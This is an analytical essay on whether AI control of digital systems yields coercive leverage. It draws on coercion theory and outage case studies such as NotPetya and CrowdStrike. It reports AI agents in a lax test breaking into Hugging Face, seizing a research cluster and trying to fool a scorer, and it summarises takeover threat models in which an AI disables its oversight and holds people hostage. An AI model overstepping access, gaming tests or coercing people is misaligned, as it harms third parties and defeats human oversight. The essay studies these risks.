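# How much coercive leverage control over digital systems gives, and what real outages say about AI hostage scenarios

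## What is the AI hostage scenario, and why is it taken seriously?

The AI hostage scenario is a hypothetical emergency in which an AI system gains control of computers that a society depends on and threatens to disrupt them unless people meet its demands. The computers might run a power grid, a payment network or a telephone system. The AI might demand money, more hardware to run on, or only a promise that nobody will switch it off. This is one of several accounts of how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, and it is unusual because the AI succeeds only if people give in.

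A misaligned AI behaves differently from how its developers and users intended. Misalignment is often minor. For example, a model that cheats on a programming test is misaligned, but somebody can usually just stop the run. A rogue AI acts against those intentions and is also outside human control. Neither term implies malice or consciousness, though headlines about "rogue" AI tend to suggest both.

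### Destroying, taking and bargaining

A rogue AI that controlled many computers could cause damage by wiping data or stopping machinery. It could also take what it needed, such as money or computing time. Or it could bargain, offering to end a disruption, or not to start one, if people handed something over or refrained from doing something. Only bargaining is coercion, which means getting someone to do or not do something by threatening harm that they can avoid by complying.

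News coverage often conflates the damage an AI could do with the leverage it would gain. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, wrote that a takeover could mean attacks on electrical grids, water and transport systems and financial institutions. Even if an AI could break these systems, an estimate of the damage would not show how much the victims would concede to avoid it. They might repair the systems themselves, manage without them for a while, or doubt that giving in would end the trouble.

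An AI that could take everything it needed would have no reason to bargain. The hostage scenario therefore assumes an AI that can do serious harm but still needs people to cooperate, or at least not to interfere, because they supply its electricity and chips and could cut its power.

### Who has described it

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an influential case that AIs could defeat humanity without having bodies. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, bases the argument mostly on how many AIs there could be. Training an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. By the estimates Karnofsky uses, whoever trained the first system with roughly human abilities could therefore use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is roughly 5 to 10% of the world's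 working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent hardware to run more copies. Karnofsky sets aside why they would turn on people and asks only whether they could win if they did.

Karnofsky grants that people could make life harder for the AIs by unplugging their servers, but answers that the AIs would look for property where nobody could shut them down. They might use threats to win over key people, such as political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs. Once the AIs had a secure base, they might also build enough destructive power that humans would be "hesitant to attack it", as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. This would be deterrence, a form of coercion that demands inaction. In Karnofsky's account, it gives the AIs time to take over, and they never settle into a lasting bargain with anyone.

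Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run consequences of AI, gave the clearest version of the scenario as a bargain in a June 2023 interview with Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. He described an AI able to "hold the world hostage", which would demand that people not interfere while it built up robots and industry that could survive without them. It might promise good treatment in return, but nobody could tell whether the promise was true. Patel objected that a government might accept terrible losses sooner than hand over power for good, knowing that takeover was the AI's aim all along. Shulman answered that people, unsure of the AI's intentions, would have to choose between certain death now and accepting its demands, perhaps trying to catch up later. He called this a "starting bargaining position", enough to hold off many countermeasures but not enough to take over everything.

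The AI's leverage in that position, however, comes from a biological weapon that could kill most people alive. In Shulman's account, the AI hacks to remove the software that humans supervise it with and to get money, though Shulman says that stealing tens of billions of dollars would not build a nation-scale military. The account does not show that a threat to shut down networks would give the AI anywhere near as much leverage as a threat to kill nearly everyone.

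The warning that focused on computer networks came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet". An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps by itself, using software tools. A botnet is a network of computers that someone has taken over with malicious software and controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge. Amodei put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the scale to keep rising if AI became more powerful without guardrails. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, reported the essay on 12 September 2026, the day it came out, so the forecast window runs from March to September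 2027.

Amodei's forecast is about damage. It mentions no demand, and it could come true even if the swarm wanted nothing from people. The hostage scenario combines Amodei's botnet with Shulman's bargaining, and that combination is the part that needs testing.

International relations scholars have also taken up the wider worry about losing control of AI. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) consider it alongside two older dangers of arms races, being overtaken by a rival and setting off a war. They argue that a state with a decisive lead in AI might put itself at the top of a world that now has no ruler, but that an AI that escaped control "might itself become the hierarch". RAND, an American research institute, has run a crisis exercise to rehearse a government's response to an AI emergency.

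### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Amodei's main evidence was an incident from two months earlier. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It tested them on ExploitGym, a collection of 898 exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI reduced the safeguards for the test to see the most that the models could do. Its models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the exercises, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and some may have no solution. Nearly all the exercises that the agents later discussed with one another were among those 198.

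OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without communicating with the others. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 of them used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

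The agents' purpose was narrow. Most of them already had the right answer to their exercise, but they had reached it through a shortcut. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject the answer for that reason, and they were looking for a way to fool it. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, it said that the models had been after the test solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The campaign did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run the check they were trying to get around.

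OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, took full control of one, and obtained limited private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also used four accounts on four other services. Within OpenAI, agents gained full administrator access to a research cluster. On 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the intrusion public, OpenAI's security team received the alert that led it to discover this activity.

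The harm was small by comparison. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with the models and datasets the public uses. The company had to rebuild the affected machines and replace credentials, and when it published the disclosure it was still checking whether the agents had affected any customer's data. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data or its products. The incident mainly delayed its work. It paused part of its training, and in late August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. Amodei considers the episode a grave warning but accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal.

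The incident is evidence for only part of a hostage scenario. AI agents gained wide access to other people's computers over several days, against their developer's wishes, but they made no threats or demands. The closest they came to negotiating, in OpenAI's account, was when one agent proposed sending a dataset's owner a single polite email asking for access. It asked the other agents to approve or veto the idea and was refused, on the ground that writing to a real person without explicit consent would go too far.

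The details call for some caution, because Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts to review. The transcripts were so long that they left much of the reading to AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

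### What the sceptics say

Much of the argument since July has been over whether anything went rogue. "Was this really running amok? No," the cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward told Scientific American. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Ortutay that the agents did exactly what OpenAI had trained them to do, inside a test environment with extremely lax security. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, attributes the incident to neglected engineering practice. She argues that talk of machine autonomy helps OpenAI escape blame and makes its products look powerful. Newport's *Did OpenAI's new model go rogue?* adds that a system built for ExploitGym is meant to break into servers.

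They have a good case on negligence, and OpenAI's own findings support it. When the company later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Its monitoring system was not running during the original tests. OpenAI says the system would otherwise have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

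Negligence explains how the agents got out, but not what they did afterwards. The exercises called for attacks on practice targets, not on another company. One agent reasoned that it "should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused, but carried on once another agent told it to go ahead. Others read the message board and declined to join in. The agents that went ahead fit the definition of rogue AI given above, even if they had no malice and no aim beyond a test score. Such behaviour was not confined to one careless laboratory. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, saw models from both Anthropic and OpenAI act in potentially harmful ways towards real people and organisations during its own tests.

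Amodei's forecast is a much larger claim, and security specialists have been harder on it. Sabin (2026) collected their objections in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify called a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet is a patchwork of networks and technologies. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, pointed to running costs. An ordinary botnet runs on hijacked devices and costs its owner little, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and a lot of computing power. The provider of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, and even with a freely available model, somebody has to pay for the computers. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told Ortutay that the most capable models need massive data centres and that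 few places in the world could host a runaway copy.

Others quoted in the same two reports were more worried. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, because compromising a few widely used software suppliers would be enough to cause global effects. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of new technologies, told Ortutay that an AI might arrange to run on an outside provider's machines, where its developer could no longer switch it off.

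These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a swarm could do billions in damage and still fall far short of holding the internet hostage. Lee's point about computing power seems the strongest objection. It matters for bargaining because an AI that depends on scarce data centres could lose access to them, and so has a reason to bargain for it.

Dhamani thought it more useful to ask what "take over" would mean in practice. It is also useful to ask how much leverage a takeover would give in a negotiation. If a swarm seized many important computers and, unlike the agents of July 2026, made a demand, its leverage would be the largest concession its target would make to avoid the threatened harm.

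## When does the power to disrupt become the power to bargain?

*Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling's 1966 book about how states use threats, is the classic account of how harm turns into leverage. Its opening chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, separates brute force from coercion. Brute force takes or blocks things regardless of what the other side wants, so it fails when the attacker needs somebody to do something. Schelling remarks that by force alone we cannot even lead a horse to water, because we have to drag it. Pain can achieve more because a victim may do anything they can to make it stop, which is why Schelling claims that "the power to hurt is bargaining power".

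### What a threat needs in order to work

The power to hurt brings concessions only if the target understands what the attacker wants and believes that refusing will bring harm and that complying will prevent or end it. The harm must also be worse for the target than meeting the demand. An AI that shut down a payment network without telling anyone what it wanted could do great damage and gain no concession.

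Threats are often hard to believe because carrying one out usually hurts the attacker too. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) modeled this as a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then decides whether to punish. A threatener can seem more serious by making the punishment irrevocable or by staking something on not backing down. It can also leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational itself.

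An attacker who controls computers could demonstrate what it can do, but a demonstration gives the target a chance to develop countermeasures, as the security researcher Miguel Alberto Gomez points out in the Elcano Royal Institute's *Coercion and Cyberspace*. Once a disruption is under way, the threat is easier to believe, but the target has more reason to wonder whether paying would end the disruption.

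The second doubt is about assurance, the target's reason to believe that the harm will stop if it complies. In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) argues that scholars and governments have neglected assurance. He studied attempts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear weapons work, and found that a lack of assurance was an obstacle more often than a lack of credible threats. In the 1990s, for example, Saddam Hussein saw no reason to cooperate, and told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors". Pauly describes an "assurance dilemma", in which the steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise to stop less believable.

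Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro similarly argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that power strengthens threats but weakens assurances. The historical record is at least consistent with this. *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011) covers 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something or face military force. The target fully complied in 41% of them. Challengers with larger military budgets than their targets succeeded 36% of the time, compared with 60% for the others. Sechser warns that such simple comparisons do not establish causes, and weaker states may choose their threats more carefully.

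### Demanding action and demanding inaction

Sechser's cases are all compellence. Schelling introduced the word in *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, to distinguish threats that demand a change from deterrence. He illustrates the difference with two cars. A driver who has parked across your path can wait, and you decide whether to collide. To make that driver move, you have to approach so fast that you can no longer stop, and convince them of this while they still have time to move.

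Scholars usually hold that compellence is harder than deterrence. The attacker often has to start the harm and keep it going until the target gives in, so it must be able to endure the consequences for that long. It also needs a deadline. If the deadline is too short, the target cannot comply in time, and if it is too long, "compliance becomes unnecessary". The demand itself tends to be less clear, because "go back" does not specify how far. Assurance is also harder, because a state that tells you to retreat a mile cannot easily prove that it will not demand a second, whereas a state that threatens to shoot if you advance proves its good faith every day that you stay put and it holds its fire.

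Sechser lists further explanations from other scholars: giving in may invite more demands or offend national honour, and people particularly dislike losing what they already have. But the evidence for the overall comparison is weaker than the agreement on it suggests, because Sechser's dataset contains no deterrent threats to compare with the 41%, and successful deterrence is hard to observe. Schelling noted, for example, that nobody can be sure NATO kept the Soviet Union out of Western Europe.

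If an AI had already seized a hospital's computers and demanded only to be left running, it would be telling the staff to stop trying to get them back. Schelling observes that deterring something already in progress has some of the character of compellence. Sechser would classify a demand to accept a completed seizure as deterrence, because the target need only do nothing, but he grants that the same threat can look deterrent to one side and compellent to the other. A hospital would be unlikely to accept the hijacking as normal, especially if its systems stayed down, so even a demand to be left alone would run into most of the problems of compellence.

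### Dependence, and harm already done

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) defined A's power over B as the amount of B's resistance that A could overcome, and set it equal to B's dependence on A. This dependence rises with how much B wants something that A controls, and falls as B finds it easier to get elsewhere, though an expensive or difficult alternative reduces it less. On this definition, power belongs to a relationship, so saying that somebody "has power" means little without saying over whom.

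Schelling gives an example from June 1945, when French troops had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and refused to leave. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops withdrew. The threat worked because the army had no other source of supplies.

Emerson's examples include lenders, employers and friends, who all provide something. A hostage-taker instead puts itself between people and a service they already had. The dependence it creates lasts only until they restore the service or find a substitute. Emerson expected the weaker side in any unequal relationship to look for alternatives or learn to want the thing less. The weaker side can also join with others to deny the stronger side alternatives of its own. But making a concession less painful leaves the weaker side just as open to the next demand.

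Harm already done gives no leverage by itself, since a concession cannot undo it. Schelling writes that targets comply because they expect more violence, and that a compeller must be able to stop or reverse what it has started. He once made a vague threat of anger to his own children, which became useless as soon as one of them pointed out that "Daddy's mad already". Likewise, an attacker that has permanently destroyed a company's records cannot sell them back. Past damage can still show the target what the attacker is capable of, and it may have slowed the repairs, but it gives leverage only by changing what the target expects next.

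### A condition for giving in

A simple inequality brings these ideas together. A target concedes when

D + F < qS

Here D is the loss from meeting the demand, F is the harm from showing that extortion works, S is the loss that compliance would avoid, and q is the chance that the attacker keeps its word.

A target that refuses bears S, the losses until it restores the service itself. If it complies, it bears D and F for certain and avoids S only with probability q. Complying is worthwhile if the expected saving, qS, is larger than D and F together. The attacker's leverage is therefore qS minus F, or zero if F is larger than qS. If the disruption has not yet begun, the target should also reduce S to allow for the chance that the threat is a bluff.

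*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on what makes threats succeed, notes that extortion and ordinary haggling have the same payoff structure, because both sides do better if the target pays than if the attacker carries out the threat. The difference is that paying an extortionist can show the attacker, and any others watching, that threats work on this target.

Suppose an outage costs $100 million a day. The target would need 10 days to restore service itself, but only 2 if it complied and the attacker cooperated. Compliance would then save 8 days of losses, so S is $800 million. If q is 0.5 and F is $150 million, the expected saving is $400 million and the target would pay up to $250 million. The outage would cost $1 billion if the target refused, so the attacker's leverage is a quarter of the damage it can do.

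Suppose that good backups cut the target's own restoration time to 4 days. S falls to $200 million and the expected saving to $100 million, which is less than F. No payment is worthwhile, even though the outage would still cost $400 million. The table shows how other changes to the example affect the result.

| Illustrative case ($ million) | S | qS | Most the target would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
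| Original example | 800 | 400 | 250 |
| Backups cut restoration to 4 days | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| A fallback halves the daily loss | 400 | 200 | 50 |
| The target puts q at 0.2 | 800 | 160 | 10 |
| The daily loss grows by $20 million each day | 1,680 | 840 | 690 |

The target's position also improves as it makes repairs. After five days of work in the original example, it has lost $500 million, but only five days remain. Complying then would save three of those days, worth an expected $150 million. F cancels out that saving, so the attacker has no leverage left, even though half the damage is still to come.

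A buffer reduces the attacker's leverage only if it lasts longer than compliance takes. A stock that kept the service going for the first two days would save the target $200 million, but it would not change the attacker's leverage, because the target would have lost those two days of service whether it complied or not.

The least certain number is usually q. In *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of his book, Pauly discusses WannaCry, ransomware that struck 230,000 computers in 150 countries in May 2017. The hackers demanded $300 to $600 from each victim, but a week later only about 300 had paid, for a total of some $95,000. Pauly attributes this to victims' lack of assurance that paying would work, since the hackers made little effort to restore anyone's files. That is plausible, but some victims may have had backups or lost nothing worth $300. The role of assurance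 is clearer in Baltimore, where the mayor refused to pay $76,000 after a ransomware attack in 2019, partly because nobody could guarantee that the city's files would be unlocked.

An attacker could raise q by building a record of keeping its word, but it also has a reason to break its word. Slantchev's lecture notes *Credible Commitments* point out that a threat burdens the person who made it when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. Once a target has paid, an attacker that keeps its promise has to give up its hold on the system. It gains from doing so mainly if it wants future targets to trust it.

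### When losses grow or people die

Outages often become more costly as they go on, because stocks run out and workarounds become harder to sustain. Suppose the loss in the example is $100 million on the first day and rises by $20 million each day after that. A target that needs 10 days to recover would now pay up to $690 million, nearly three times as much as before. One that can recover in 4 days would still pay nothing. Growing losses therefore help an attacker most against targets that are slow to repair. The leverage also lasts longer. After five days of repair, the slow target would still pay up to $240 million, whereas with constant losses it would pay nothing.

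Potential deaths can make S so large that a target would accept a very low chance of the attacker keeping its word. If D and F total $400 million, a target facing an avoidable loss of $800 million needs q to be above 0.5. If it valued the avoidable loss, including lives, at $8 billion, q would only need to be above 0.05. Pauly similarly argues that states accept a greater risk of betrayal to escape more severe punishment, but he insists that some assurance is always necessary.

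Even so, a threat to life does not always bring leverage, because people might die before anyone could meet the demand. Conceding cannot undo deaths that have already happened, and those deaths may leave the survivors less willing to bargain. Large threats also tend to come with large demands. In Carl Shulman's scenario, the AI threatens to kill most people alive, so S is almost unlimited, but D may be the permanent loss of human control, and nobody can estimate q. D also includes the harm from any worse threat that the concession lets the AI make later.

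### Anger, pride and divided decisions

The formula assumes that the target is a single decision-maker who cares only about outcomes, but people also care about whether they are being forced. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles used to say that the United States had no vital interest in Quemoy, a small island that its ally Taiwan held just off the Chinese coast, but could not let it be evacuated under duress. Schelling writes that more Chinese pressure always led to more determination to resist. He makes a similar point about the American naval base at Guantanamo, where Fidel Castro had turned off the water. The Americans might have left if an earthquake had cut the supply and tankers had proved too expensive, but leaving because of Castro would have been a conspicuous act of submission.

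One could count humiliation as part of D, but then D would depend on how the attacker made the demand as well as on what it asked for. Schelling suggests that a vague or private demand can be less embarrassing to meet, though it is also harder to understand. Anger is harder to account for, because a target that wants revenge may accept losses much larger than those it would suffer by giving in. Gomez adds that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, which can lead them to resist even when resisting does them much more harm than giving in.

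The people who decide whether to give in may also not be the ones who suffer. The early bombing of London in 1940 could frighten Londoners into fleeing, but for Churchill it mostly caused inefficiency, and a few casualties were not going to coerce him. Schelling describes Hitler as impossible to coerce, unlike some of his generals, who plotted against him and failed. Similarly, a company hit by an outage may bear only a small part of the harm to its customers, and Pauly notes that victims with cyber insurance are more likely to pay. A company can therefore benefit from paying a ransom that would be too expensive for society as a whole.

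Groups also take time to agree. In the example with constant losses, a board that argued for five days while its engineers worked would no longer have any reason to pay, but it would have lost $500 million, some of which an early deal might have saved. To choose well on the first day, the board would need to know how long repairs would take. Ellsberg stressed that the payoffs in such a game are subjective estimates, and an attacker can profit from a bad one. If the board expected repairs to take 10 days when they would take 4, it might pay $250 million for help that was not worth having.

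## How fast did NotPetya and other mass software failures spread, and how long did repair take?

On 27 June 2017, destructive software called NotPetya began spreading from Ukraine, and within a day it had reached at least 65 countries. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. NotPetya reached its first victims through a tax-filing program that nearly every business in Ukraine used, then copied itself across their internal networks, including those of multinationals with a Ukrainian office. It brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in 45 seconds, according to Andy Greenberg's 2018 reconstruction of the attack in Wired.

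Repair was much slower than the spread. It also matters more for leverage, which depends on how long the target needs to restore a service without the attacker's help (the restoration time).

### How Maersk recovered

The best-documented victim is A.P. Møller-Maersk, a Danish group that handled about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. All its applications and data became unavailable. On the first day, Fortune (2017) cited a Dutch broadcaster's report that the attack had hit 17 of the 76 terminals run by APM Terminals, the group's port company. By the next morning Maersk could not accept new orders, according to Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017). But later that day it was taking bookings again through an outside platform, as Gronholt-Pedersen (2017) reported in *Maersk Booking System Back In Action after Cyber Attack*.

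The ports recovered at different speeds. On 30 June, APM Terminals' *Cyber-attack update* (2017) listed six terminals, from Spain to Argentina, that had resumed work since the previous day, all at reduced productivity. One terminal in Rotterdam was still badly affected. Søren Skou, Maersk's chief executive, told investors that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. That seems slightly too short, because the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million* (2017) reports that the group's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July.

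Maersk's ships sailed normally throughout. On land, staff organised work over WhatsApp and Twitter and on Post-it notes, and terminals in New York and New Jersey went back to paper documents. Jim Hagemann Snabe, Maersk's chairman, later said that employees had handled 80% of the usual volume by hand, according to SecurityWeek's *Maersk Reinstalled 50,000 Computers After NotPetya Attack*. Working by hand was a fallback, a slower or cruder way of providing a service, and Ships & Ports' *Maersk businesses returning to normal after cyber-attack* reports that it slowed the release of imported containers in the second week. Maersk waived late fees on containers it had been unable to release, in most places for 27 June to 9 July.

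Maersk's repair took between ten days and five weeks, depending on what one counts. Smith (2017) reported in *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* that Maersk reopened its key applications on 3 July and expected all 1,500 to work within another week. Snabe said that the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days. In Maersk's *Q2 2017 Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), Skou says that volumes were back to normal after two weeks. Deloitte helped with the work, and its *Delivering sustainable transformation* says that rebuilding the "entire technology estate" took five weeks and involved more than 130 Deloitte staff. Deloitte was advertising its services, but the figures are compatible, because a company can resume serving its customers long before it has finished repairing its computers.

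Maersk expected the attack to cost $200 million to $300 million in lost July revenue, extra running costs and rebuilding. The effects lasted into the autumn. Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017) attributes a 2.5% fall in the container line's volumes and a 3.9% rise in its unit costs to the recovery from the attack. The world market grew by 5% that quarter. The group still kept to its profit forecast for the year.

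### What it cost the other victims

NotPetya hit at least one company harder than Maersk. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, collected the losses reported by eight listed companies outside Ukraine and Russia.

| Company | Reported loss ($ million) | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | 670 | Drug manufacturing, research and sales |
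| FedEx | 400 | Deliveries by its European subsidiary TNT |
| Maersk | 300 | Bookings and port terminals |
| Mondelez | 180 | Food logistics |
| Reckitt Benckiser | 117 | Production, shipping and invoicing |
| Nuance | 92 | Dictation and transcription for hospitals |
| Beiersdorf | 43 | Email at various sites |
| WPP | 15 | Systems at an advertising group |

Some of these companies took much longer than Maersk to recover. Six weeks after the attack, TNT was still using manual processes and its customers still faced delays. Merck borrowed doses of a vaccine against cancer-causing viruses from a US government stockpile because its production had stopped, though it also cited higher demand than expected. The attack cost Merck $260 million in sales in 2017 and another $150 million in 2018. In a 2018 briefing published by The American Presidency Project, a US official said that several American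 hospitals could not create electronic records for more than a week.

The total damage from NotPetya is uncertain. In its February 2018 statement, the White House called the attack the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history, but put the damage only at "billions of dollars". The usual $10 billion figure is a White House estimate that Greenberg's article popularized. RAND researchers have published a range of $3 billion to $57 billion.

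Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security company ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. The eight companies in the table lost a total of $1.8 billion. If those losses were the other 20%, total damage would be $9 billion, close to the White House figure. The match is partly luck, because there were other foreign victims and ESET may have been counting infected computers rather than money.

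### Why it gave no leverage

NotPetya was built to destroy data, but infected computers displayed a ransom note, and for the first day or so most people took it for ransomware, software that locks or steals data so that its operator can demand payment. The Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade later said that it had "masqueraded as ransomware". Crosignani and colleagues note that its makers had not designed it to keep track of the codes that would have unlocked each victim's data, so nobody could have restored the files in return for payment.

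The chance q that compliance would end the harm was therefore zero, and so was the attackers' leverage. A few victims might have paid before researchers examined the software and showed that paying was useless. There is also no sign that the attackers wanted a concession. They wanted to damage Ukraine's economy, which they could do without anyone's cooperation.

Even if a working decryption code had existed, it would have been worth less to Maersk than the company's loss of up to $300 million. Part of that loss came before anybody could have negotiated, and staff would have had to check and clean the machines anyway. Volumes were back to normal after two weeks, so a code that arrived on the fourth or fifth day could have saved at most about ten days of partial disruption.

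### Losses passed to customers

Maersk's accounts don't include other companies' losses from the disruption. Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure these losses among 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared each one's profits before and after the attack with those of similarly sized, unconnected companies in the same country and industry. For example, a medical equipment maker that shipped with Maersk would be compared with a similar one that used a rival line. Their data cover 15,781 companies from 2014 to 2018. The comparison works because a customer's own security had nothing to do with whether its supplier had an office in Ukraine.

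Customers' operating profits fell by an amount equal to 1.3% of their assets, about a quarter of the typical company's profit. The study converts this into a loss of $7.3 billion, four times what the eight companies lost. It calls the figure conservative, but the reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.1% to 2.5% of assets, or from under $1 billion to about $14 billion. If the central estimate is right, the eight companies and their customers lost $9.1 billion, not counting losses in Ukraine, so $10 billion is probably too low for the full cost of NotPetya.

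The harm reached the eight companies' direct customers, but the study found no significant effect on the companies' suppliers or on their customers' customers. Among the direct customers, those with four or fewer suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss, as Emerson's account of power would predict.

Customers got through the disruption by running down their cash and drawing on existing bank credit, at somewhat higher interest rates, and did not cut jobs or investment. Crosignani and colleagues point out that the shock was temporary and came in good economic times, so a longer one, or one that also disabled the banks, might have done more harm. Within six months, the customers had also formed 13 to 15% more new relationships with alternative suppliers than similar companies had, and in 2018 they were more likely to drop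 the supplier that had failed them.

A company that counted only its own losses when deciding whether to pay a ransom would therefore have left out about four-fifths of the measured harm. An attacker could gain from those outside losses only if the customers or the government could make the company pay, or pay in its place.

### When everyone shares a supplier

NotPetya spread harm in two ways. Thousands of companies went down together because they used the same tax program. This was a common-mode failure, in which many systems fail at once because they share a component or supplier. Those companies' customers suffered losses through a cascade, in which a failure spreads from one service to others that depend on it. Both kinds of failure can also happen within a company. The advertising group WPP lost only $15 million, partly because it had never fully integrated its systems, so they had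 less in common.

A single fault can disable many computers at once without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American company, sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its security software. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, according to Microsoft, or less than 1% of all Windows machines. The crashes mattered because large organisations buy CrowdStrike's product for computers they cannot do without.

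Airlines cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and estimated its loss at $500 million. A study of 2,232 American hospitals, published in JAMA Network Open in 2025, found signs of disruption at 759 of them.

CrowdStrike released a correction within the 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines could not start properly and so could not receive it. Technicians had to repair these one at a time, often in person. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were running again by 25 July, but still only about 99% by 29 July.

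Three cloud failures in the autumn of 2025 ended much sooner. Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet, so a fault at one can take down thousands of unrelated services. On 20 October a fault in the system that directs traffic to an Amazon database disabled apps such as Snapchat and disrupted several British banks. Amazon fixed the original fault in about three hours, but other parts of its cloud depended on the database and took another twelve to recover. The outage was therefore both a common-mode failure for Amazon's customers and a cascade within Amazon. Nine days later a mistaken configuration change at Microsoft disrupted websites and check-in systems, including those of Alaska Airlines. On 18 November an oversized internal file at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, cut off access to ChatGPT and X.

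| Failure | Main service back | Normal operation |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya at Maersk, June 2017 | 6 days | 2 weeks (full rebuild: 5 weeks) |
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 6 days (97% of machines) | About 10 days (99%) |
| Amazon, October 2025 | 3 hours (original fault) | 15 hours |
| Microsoft, October 2025 | Gradually, over several hours | About 8 hours |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 hours | 6 hours |

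These differences depend on how much of the repair could be done centrally, not on the number of victims. The cloud companies could reverse a change centrally, on machines they still controlled, so one repair served every customer. CrowdStrike had an equally simple correction but could not deliver it, and Maersk had to reinstall nearly everything. Sharing a supplier therefore makes a failure wider but can also make it shorter, provided that the supplier keeps control of its own systems. In a hostage scenario, the supplier might have lost that control.

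### Is digital damage reversible?

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher at the University of Kent, argues that people greatly overestimate what such events can cost. In *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* (2024), he says that an event's reach matters less than how hard the damage is to undo. WannaCry reached about 150 countries and cost about $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian mostly struck Florida and the Carolinas and cost around $100 billion.

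Electricity gives a closer comparison. A cyberattack in Ukraine in 2015 cut power to 230,000 people for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week in 2021, because crews had to reach and replace over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers that the storm had destroyed. Software can fail in many places at once, but the failure usually leaves the equipment intact.

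Johansmeyer's *Rewriting History* (2026) lists 24 cyber catastrophes since 1998, each with many victims and a loss above $800 million in 2025 dollars. Their losses total about $356 billion. The same article puts losses from natural disasters in 2024 alone at $320 billion, while Johansmeyer's January 2026 slides, *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost?*, put them at $635.8 billion. On either figure, natural disasters in that one year caused losses comparable to those from all 24 cyber catastrophes.

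Johansmeyer admits that the catalogue is a rough guide at best. Two email worms of 2003 and 2004, SoBig and MyDoom, make up about 41% of the total, and the catalogue's estimates for them match those of a consultancy that other experts accused of spreading fear. NotPetya, which the White House called the costliest cyberattack in history, ranks only tenth. The seven events since 2013 add up to less than $25 billion.

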